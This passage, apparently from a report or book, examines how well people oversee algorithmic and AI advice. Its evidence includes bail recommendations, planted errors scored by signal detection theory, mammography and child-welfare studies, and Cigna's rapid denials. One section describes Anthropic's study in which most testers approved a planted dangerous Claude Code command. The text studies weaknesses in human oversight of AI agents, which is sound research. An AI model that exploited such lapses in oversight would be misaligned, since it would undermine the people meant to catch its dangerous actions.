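The Dane County printout combined a prediction, a recommendation and a criminal record, so the trial can't show which of them affected the decisions. A change in Kentucky law helps to separate their effects. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013.

Kentucky judges set bail by telephone. A court officer described the case and could also give the defendant's risk rating from a points system, which was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the points system the same but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason as short as "flight risk".

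Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright estimates that the law raised this rate by 15 percentage points, using high-risk cases to account for other changes at the time. We can compare Kentucky with Dane County if we treat release as the "recommended" decision even before the law.

| | Dane County | Kentucky (low and moderate risk) |
|---|---|---|
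| Agreement without the recommendation | 70% | 31% |
| Agreement with it | 76% | 46% |
| Override rate | 24% | 54% |
| Net decisions moved, per 100 | 6 | 15 |
| Share of disagreements settled the recommended way | 19% | 22% |

The recommendation changed more decisions in Kentucky than in Dane County, even though Kentucky's judges overrode it more than twice as often and so seem far more independent by that measure. Assuming that seeing the recommendation led no official to decide against it, about a third of agreements in Kentucky were due to it, compared with 7% in Dane County. The last row suggests that officials in the two places were about equally willing to give way to the recommendation. Most of the difference in override rates comes from how much each recommendation differed from what officials were already doing.

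The Kentucky figures are less certain because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 15 points may come from judges who had not used it before. Albright partly addresses this by comparing defendants on either side of the line between moderate risk (scores up to 13) and high risk (14 or more). After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. But they had already been 6.5 points more likely before it, because their label was milder and fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. The remaining 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate for people with a score of 14. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the rest, that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by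 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

Judges who already knew the defendant's risk level learned nothing new about him from the recommendation, so it probably didn't persuade them that he was safer. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the rule. Some judges may also have followed it because they thought they ought to follow a policy the legislature had chosen.

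Albright describes similar evidence in two other settings. After US immigration authorities stopped recommending release for some detainees, release rates fell by half, though the risk predictions changed at the same time. Another study found that when mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines made the recommendations too high or too low, the sentences were affected.

### Objections to hiding the advice

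Officials who know a tool well may imitate it when they can't see its advice. A commissioner who has read hundreds of printouts may learn that the tool usually recommends cash bail after a missed court date, and start to impose it herself. Her decisions would then match the tool's advice more often in the half of cases where it is hidden, and the trial would underestimate the tool's influence. If she imitated the tool perfectly, the measured effect would be zero even though the tool had shaped every decision.

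Imai and colleagues assume that showing the tool in one case does not affect the decision in another, and they report evidence that supports this. But commissioners handled both kinds of case for two and a half years, switching between them, and gradual learning could be hard to detect. The county had also started using the tool a month before the trial. An analyst could check whether commissioners learned to imitate the tool by seeing whether their agreement with it rose over time in the half of cases where it was hidden, or by calculating what it would have recommended for arrests made before the county adopted it. A trial could avoid most of the problem by never showing the tool to some officials, but it would then need many more officials.

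The objection that hiding useful advice is unethical has less force when nobody knows whether the advice is useful. Danser and colleagues found that 28% of people in the shown group and 27% in the hidden group went on to commit a new crime, and the tool made no significant difference to missed court dates or days in jail either. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), the county planned to print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the study's final report.

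The objection is much stronger for a warning that is known to prevent deaths. A hospital could instead give copies of old cases to doctors who have not seen the warnings, although doctors may take less care when no patient is waiting. Hiding the advice can also be unlawful. Once Kentucky required judges to consider the risk level, a court could not have withheld it from half of them. Researchers in such places may have to compare decisions made before and after a rule change.

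Language models create a more practical difficulty, because the method also needs a recommendation for the cases where the advice was hidden. That is easy to get when the model gives one answer per file. In the published version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama3, an open language model, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was harsher than the commissioners. The commissioners never saw its answers, so the comparison doesn't measure its influence on them, but researchers could use the cases decided without advice to calculate how often unaided decisions agree with any later system.

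Advice that emerges from a conversation has no equivalent for someone who never had the conversation. Researchers can still compare average outcomes, as Maier and colleagues did with donations, but a chatbot that persuaded some people to give more and others to give less could leave the average unchanged.

### When a small effect supports concurrence

If staff agree with a system nearly as often when they can't see its recommendations as when they can, they would probably have reached most of the same answers themselves. Commissioners in Dane County agreed with the tool 69.9% of the time without seeing its recommendations and 75.5% of the time when they saw them. If seeing a recommendation never moved anyone away from it, 93% of the agreements (69.9 / 75.5) would have happened without the tool. If commissioners had stopped using their own judgment altogether, agreement would have risen to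 nearly 100%.

How much a small effect proves depends on how much room there was for a large one. Suppose officials adopt the advice unread in a share *s* of cases, regardless of what it says, and decide the rest as they would have done alone. The effect on agreement is then:

effect = *s* × (1 − unaided agreement)

An effect of two percentage points in Dane County would mean that *s* was about 7%. In an office where unaided agreement is 98%, the same effect would mean that *s* was 100% and that nobody was using their own judgment. A manager should therefore divide the effect by the rate of unaided disagreement before treating a small effect as reassuring.

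The trial also needs about 2,200 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 93% to 95%. If a trial with 200 cases finds "no significant effect," decision-makers may still have surrendered a good deal of their judgment.

The formula assumes that officials are as likely to skip a hard case as an easy one, which is probably wrong. A commissioner might study the difficult files and sign the routine ones unread. If she would have agreed with the tool on every routine file anyway, the measured effect would be zero, however many she signed unread. If the tool had confused the person in one of those files with someone of the same name, the trial would not show whether she would have noticed.

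## Planting wrong advice to test whether people notice

The most direct way to test whether a commissioner would notice a wrong recommendation is to insert one on purpose, known as a seeded error, and see whether she rejects it. For example, researchers can give her a file in which the tool has confused the defendant with someone of the same name. A trial that hides the advice can't show whether she would notice the mistake, and an ordinary log can't show whether she would have followed the advice if it had been wrong.

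A doctor who can read wrist images well but signs the program's reports without reading them has a flawless record as long as the program is right. The program's real mistakes would reveal that she isn't checking, but nobody knows which recommendations are wrong until later, if ever. Planting an error solves this problem because the testers know from the start which recommendation is wrong.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

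Suppose Ms Grant and Ms Cole work in a benefits office where 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong. Each reviews 2,000 recommendations and overrides 100.

| | Ms Grant | Ms Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 40 of 1,900 (2.1%) | 95 of 1,900 (5%) |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Ms Grant rejects wrong advice nearly 30 times as often as right advice, while Ms Cole rejects both equally often. Ms Cole could have got the same figures by overriding every twentieth recommendation without reading any of them.

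Signal detection theory quantifies this difference. It assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Her impressions of right recommendations form a bell curve, and her impressions of wrong ones form a second curve of the same shape, usually shifted toward "more wrong". She rejects every recommendation that looks more wrong than some threshold.

Her sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

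sensitivity = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −2.03 for 2.1%. Ms Grant's sensitivity is therefore 0.25 + 2.03, or about 2.3. Ms Cole's is 0, because her two shares are the same.

A second formula gives the position of the threshold, which measures a reviewer's general tendency to accept advice:

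tendency to accept = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice rejected) + z(share of right advice rejected)]

This measure is 0 when the threshold is halfway between the two curves and rises as the reviewer needs more convincing before she rejects anything. It is 0.89 for Ms Grant and 1.64 for Ms Cole.

A sensitivity well above 0 is good evidence of retained judgment, because something other than the recommendation must be affecting the reviewer's decisions. A sensitivity of 0 is harder to interpret, because Ms Cole may not be reading the files, or she may read them in full but not know the rules well enough to spot a mistake. Unlike the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues calculate, sensitivity does not require a record of her initial judgment.

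It does require both shares, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Many studies report only the catches.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It can ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the program presents.

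Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no, though a developer may reject a sound plan simply because she wants something else. Most of the commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, are probably safe and routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The 97% also leaves out decisions that users gave up in advance by starting in a mode that skips the prompts, as they do in a quarter of interactive sessions.

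To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

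The 97% comes from customers working on their own projects, where dangerous commands are presumably rare, while the 13.6% comes from paid testers in an environment built for the study. The two figures shouldn't be combined, and they don't show that customers leave 86% of the prompts they approve unread or would miss 86% of dangerous commands on their own computers.

The testers' sensitivity also depends on how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which customers refuse all prompts, their sensitivity was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, the same rate as for harmful commands, it was 0 and the 143 catches were due to chance. Using the customers' 3% for the testers would again mix the two groups.

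Fading attention may well be the main cause of the drop from 17% to 5%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Testers who had just approved 50 harmless commands also had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, so they may have become more willing to approve commands without becoming worse at recognising dangerous ones.

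Anthropic published these results when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is very low for professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and with 1,053 testers the margin of error is about two percentage points. Whatever the reason, most of these testers' approvals gave little protection against a dangerous command.

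### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared how people respond to right and wrong advice on the same task. A test that shows each person one planted error can't make that comparison. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

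Shaw and Nave looked for what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, across 9,593 trials in which one person answered one puzzle. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it. The last column shows the sensitivity formula applied to each group's combined figures.

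| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

In most conditions, people followed wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. The negative value under time pressure is probably noise, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the time limit changed how selective people were.

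A serious limitation of these rates is that participants chose when to consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, they consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. People who could see the solution had less reason to ask, so the 79.8% mostly describes people who wanted help and probably overstates how often the whole group would have followed a wrong answer if everyone had been shown one.

Shaw and Nave also report accuracy for everyone, whether or not they consulted the chatbot. This comparison is fair because the researchers randomized who had access to the chatbot and when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

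People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, which is about 42 puzzles in 100. But access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by only 14 percentage points. By this rough estimate, the person would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway in about 28 of those 42 cases, often with the same tempting answer.

Shaw and Nave count every case in which a participant followed the chatbot's wrong answer as surrender, which gives a rate of 73.2% across the three experiments. Some of those people may have worked on the puzzle, made the usual mistake, and found that the chatbot agreed. Others may have copied the answer without thinking about the puzzle, even if they would have made the same mistake themselves. The experiments can't separate these cases because participants did not record an answer before consulting the chatbot.

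In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they answered correctly, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without the bonus and feedback, and followed its right answers slightly more often. Many people in the other group could therefore have caught more errors than they did. The bonus and feedback also raised accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so the other group may not have been trying very hard on any of the puzzles.

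Feedback also taught people that the chatbot was often wrong, which gave them a good reason to trust it less. Since the same participants received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell how much each contributed. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, because the AI's judgment may be better, so their term covers deference as well as surrendered judgment.

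### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how professionals handle advice in their own field. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

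| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Within each group, the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions is far too large to be due to chance.

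It is less clear how much of it the suggestions caused, because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram and the experiment did not measure how well they would have rated those 12 without help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in 2026, notes that the AI was simulated and that the results can't be applied directly to practice. Clinics would probably soon stop using a system that wrongly classified 30% of mammograms.

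Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did measure unaided performance. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the AI but only 39% with it, so inability doesn't explain most of the misses with the AI.

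However, the readers became less likely to recall healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared 21% of these women when working alone and 39% when using the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm when working alone. Only two did with the AI, even though it had put three marks on the image.

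If the readers had simply been following the AI, they should have recalled more of these women. They may have recalled fewer people of every kind in the second round, which would be a change in their threshold for recall rather than in their attention to particular cases. Or they may have been reassured by low suspicion scores, which the AI gives to each mark. On the image that AuntMinnie describes, the scores were 35%, 35% and 10%.

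When the AI missed a cancer, eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' gaze settled on points in the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. That change is small relative to the fall in cancers found, and it suggests that many readers looked at the image and still missed the cancer.

Wrong advice sometimes has a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases. When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180.

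Radiologists in real clinics can also be very unwilling to follow an AI. The trade news site DOTmed reports on a Stockholm trial in which an AI served as a third reader in the routine screening of about 55,000 women. Clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women whose mammograms were flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Many of the AI's flags were probably false alarms, so the low recall rate doesn't show that the clinicians were good at spotting its errors. But it is a reason not to assume from the experiments that radiologists generally do what an AI suggests.

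### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Planting errors in decisions about real children would be hard to justify, but a software fault once had a similar effect. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline workers a tool that scores each reported family from 1 to 20. The workers decide which reports to investigate. If the tool puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marks the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

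For more than a year, a fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, mainly by reading entries in a family's record as zero. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off, and the workers had no warning. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

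Workers investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They therefore overrode false marks more often than marks in general, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. The gap is modest, and most false marks still led to an investigation. But some of those investigations may have been right, because callers can describe dangers that don't appear in any database.

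The workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others, so the hotline workers' extra investigations seem to have been well chosen.

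De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at every report that should have had the mandatory mark. Workers investigated these about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. Yet they investigated such reports more often after the county introduced the tool (71%) than before (58%). The marks alone can't easily explain that rise if workers investigated reports that wrongly lacked one just as often. Perhaps workers learned from the tool which parts of a family's record to check.

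This is some of the best evidence that people can keep their own judgment while using a machine's advice. The workers were doing their normal jobs, with real children at risk, and didn't know anyone would study the errors. The main weakness is that the fault did not affect reports at random. Also, "wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have shown, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

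De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could look up the correct records themselves. They also suggest that showing the score without an explanation may have given workers more reason to look at the records. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is an open question whether workers who start with the tool would do as well.

### What a missed error proves

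Researchers often treat a missed error as proof that someone relied too much on the machine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias (undue acceptance of automated advice). That count would also include a trainee who studied the scan and made the same mistake on her own, a flaw that Casolin and colleagues describe in older studies.

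An investigator can reduce this problem by testing people without advice first, as Taib and colleagues did, or by planting errors that anyone who opened the file would see. For example, it takes no skill to reject a report on the left wrist of a patient who came in with a swollen right one. A doctor who signs that report almost certainly didn't compare it with the patient. But her response to such a crude error is little evidence of whether she would catch a subtle one.

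People may also miss an error because it has no consequences for them. Anthropic's testers were approving commands in someone else's test environment, where people may reasonably take less care than with their own files. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a small bonus combined with feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. A low catch rate in an unpaid or artificial task is therefore weak evidence of how often people catch errors in work that matters to them.

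A harder objection is that missing some errors can be reasonable when the system is usually right. Suppose that Ms Grant's sensitivity stays at about 2.3 and she sets her threshold to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible. Signal detection theory gives the best setting:

best tendency to accept = ln[(right advice / wrong advice) × (cost of rejecting right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)] / sensitivity

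Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 5% of the advice is wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, the best setting is ln(19) / 2.3, or about 1.3. The next table shows what she would then do in offices where errors are more or less common.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong advice she rejects | Right advice she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 44% | 0.8% |
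| 0.5% | 12% | 0.03% |

Her catch rate falls from 87% to 12%, even though she reads every file with the same attention and skill, because when errors are very rare, a recommendation that looks doubtful is usually right. The 12% is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught.

The argument is much weaker when a missed error would be a disaster. If accepting wrong advice is 199 times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best threshold for an error rate of 0.5% moves back to the halfway point, and Ms Grant should catch 87% again. That ratio doesn't seem excessive for a command that could delete a company's files, since refusing a harmless command takes only a few seconds. Reasonable trust is a poor excuse for approving dangerous commands on a real project, though a better one in a test environment where nothing was at risk. Even then, approving a command out of trust is deference, so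 it is not evidence that the reviewer controlled the decision.

The table also suggests that experiments make people look more alert than they would be at work. The advice was wrong half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and 30% of the time in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and few organisations would keep a system with error rates that high. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor commenting on breast screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancers become rarer. People probably also miss a larger share of a machine's errors as those errors become rarer, and the EDPS warns that people who supervise a system become less vigilant when it rarely fails.

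### Test images at airports

Real bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags, so for decades many airports have used threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item to the image of a real bag during routine screening. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

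Screeners have no recommendation to accept or reject, so a miss can't result from deference to a machine. But the EDPS offers the method as a model for keeping people alert when they supervise automated decisions. An office could copy it by occasionally replacing a correct recommendation with a wrong one. If the reviewer accepted it, the software would stop the decision and tell her, so that no claimant received the wrong letter.

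It takes many planted items to measure one person. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They calculated reliability, which is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has:

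new reliability = *k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. By the formula, this takes 1.71 times as many images, or 159. By the last six months of the study, the screeners caught more than 90% of the images and differed less from each other, so reaching the same reliability took 324 images.

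A benefits officer who reviews 40 recommendations a day, including one with a planted error, would need about eight months to see 159 planted errors. An office could get a useful average much sooner, because 200 planted errors spread across all its staff would put the margin of error on the overall catch rate at about seven percentage points at most. But the average would not show whether a few people caught every error while several caught none.

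The planted items also have to resemble real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners at another airport thought that about a third of the test images looked unrealistic. In covert tests at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of them, a lower share than of the test images. Screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests, so the images were a relevant test. But catching 90% of planted errors would not mean that staff catch 90% of real ones.

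Most of these systems also record only whether the screener found the planted item, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score. An airport can't calculate a screener's sensitivity without also knowing how often she stopped harmless bags.

Screeners know that the images are there. This is partly deliberate, because it keeps them looking. But it also means that their catch rate measures how people perform when they expect a test. An office that planted errors for one announced week would probably learn how its staff behave when they expect errors, and little about the rest of the year. Testing all year, as airports do, avoids this problem.

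Under permanent testing, people may start to look for the tests instead of the threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter threats as test images may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that no test image was planted. Similarly, a benefits officer who rejects a recommendation and learns that its error was not planted might conclude that the recommendation was right, even though she had found a real mistake.

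## Review times, information checks and models of ordinary decisions

Planting errors and asking for a first judgment can both change how people work. Investigators can instead study records of ordinary work, such as how long a reviewer spent on a case and which pages she opened.

### What 1.2 seconds rules out

The best-known review time comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. An algorithm flagged tests and procedures that did not match the patient's diagnosis on a company list, and doctors signed the denials.

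An average can hide large differences, since a doctor might sign most denials instantly and study a few. But it limits how many she can have studied:

share of files read ≤ average time / shortest time in which anyone could read a file

If reading a file takes at least a minute, the doctors could have read at most 2% of the files (1.2 / 60), or about 6,000. If ten seconds is enough, the limit is 12%.

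The number of cases gives a second check that does not depend on the 1.2-second figure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that real review is possible only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the time reviewers have. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, so even if she did nothing else, she had about ten seconds per claim.

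These figures are strong evidence that the doctors did not assess most of the cases. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna called it "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a legal dispute over whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires.

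A doctor who signed denials this quickly could still have been deferring to the company's list. She might have studied it, found it medically sound and decided to sign whatever denials it produced. But she would have had no view about any particular patient. One patient, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, had to appeal repeatedly over a $350 blood test. An outside doctor eventually reviewed his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. If the former employees are right, nobody had opened that record before the first decision, so nothing in it could have affected the outcome.

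### When short times are enough and long times are not

Some experts can assess a case in a few seconds. Sleep technologists classify short segments of a patient's sleep recording, and the figures in *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) imply that they took about 2.3 seconds per segment on average. On traditional recordings, they took 0.3 seconds longer when the software's recommendation was wrong. Someone who ignored the recording would have had no reason to slow down, so the difference is some evidence that the technologists were looking at it. Whether a review time is suspiciously short therefore depends on the task, because a medical file, unlike a segment of sleep, usually doesn't fit on one screen.

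People also need less time when a machine confirms what they already think. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. The second choice took 54% as long when the AI agreed with the first. If a workplace log starts timing when the recommendation appears, a reviewer who has already read the file may approve the recommendation almost as quickly as one who never opens the file.

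Long review times are even harder to interpret. The reviewer may have answered the phone, or she may have spent the time on the machine's argument instead of the case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to decide when the AI's explanation was extremely persuasive, even though timing began only after the full explanation appeared. But participants who saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation, were the most selective about when to follow it.

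People who take longer may simply be more inclined to keep their own answer. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) estimated that when the stakes were low, the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each extra unit of decision time, while the odds of giving up a wrong answer for right advice fell by about 40%. When the stakes were higher, people spent longer on decisions with the AI's help, but time was no longer clearly related to resisting wrong advice.

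Too little review time seems to do harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased an AI's influence on final judgments in pathology. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. The research found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Review times can therefore show that an office's staff had too little time to assess their cases, but not that they assessed them.

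### Counting what people open

A more direct measure is whether people looked at the information they needed to check the recommendation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the student ordered a repair. The student could check the aid's diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and flow rates, but each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for only ten seconds.

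The researchers worked out in advance which readings a student would need to verify each diagnosis, usually between two and four. They could then calculate:

extent of verification = necessary readings opened before ordering the repair / all necessary readings

A student who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75%. The most complex faults also required two test actions, which counted the same way. Unlike a catch rate, this score can be calculated for every case, including those where the machine is right.

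In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid and 14 without it. The researchers warned the first group that the aid was not perfect. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, which looks like careful supervision, but 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified that fault correctly.

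Only seven of those 18 had skipped information they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The other 11 had opened all of it and followed the aid anyway. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it worked at their usual speed. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time per reading while the aid was right, so a supervisor could not have used times from that period to predict who would miss the error.

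Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what had happened. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student responded to the wrong diagnosis, and asked the student what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid.

| What the student had done | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Left some necessary readings unopened | 6 |
| Opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
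| Opened all of them, reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | 1 |

Three of the four in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. The students might instead have noticed the low flow and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis, but that seems less likely so soon afterwards. All but four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis could recall all the readings they had checked.

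*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence from people who follow it while aware of that evidence. The six students in the first row belong to the first group, and the student in the last row belongs to the second. The four in between are harder to classify because they consulted the evidence without becoming aware of it. Their own assessment had no effect on the decision, even though a log of their clicks would show that they checked everything.

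Students who had already seen the aid make a mistake were less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. Two of 44 did so, compared with nine of 44 who had not seen a mistake. This benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that people who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about the alarms but not about the aid's diagnoses.

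Researchers have found similar behaviour in simulated prescribing. AHRQ PSNet's *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors* summarises a study in which medical students consulted drug references less often when software was checking their prescriptions, even when the software was wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people who verify more tend to make fewer of these errors, but some make them even after opening enough information to avoid them.

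Different measures of how much people check information can also conflict. In a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, people whom the researchers had warned about system errors spent less time on one level of the applicant data than the control group did (an average of 121 seconds against 234), but clicked more often there (33 times against 28). Individuals varied so much that neither difference is reliable.

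### Where radiologists look

Researchers track radiologists' eyes because counting clicks is little use when all the evidence is in one image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, with and without an AI's markings. Reading times were about the same, at 30.8 seconds with the AI and 29.4 without it. But with the AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and their eyes rested on the area of a cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They were also better at telling women with cancer from women without it.

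A log of reading times would not have shown this change. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that high scores from the AI prompted a second, more careful look and that low scores reassured the radiologists. They therefore seem to have assessed the suspicious areas more closely and the rest of the image less closely. This is helpful as long as the AI marks the cancers, but it could be harmful when the AI misses them, as the British breast screening study suggests.

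A 2026 pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found instead that radiologists took longer and looked at more of the lungs when boxes marked possible problems. Hospitals therefore cannot treat any single pattern of eye movements as the sign that a radiologist relies on the machine. Radiologists, like the students with their nitrogen readings, can also look at something without taking it in.

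### When staff know what the log records

These traces become less useful once people know that the traces are being monitored. Some partially automated cars measure force on the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports that drivers can defeat this check by placing objects on the wheel. Similarly, a reviewer can leave each file open while she does something else if she needs to show two minutes per case, or click on every tab if she needs to show complete verification.

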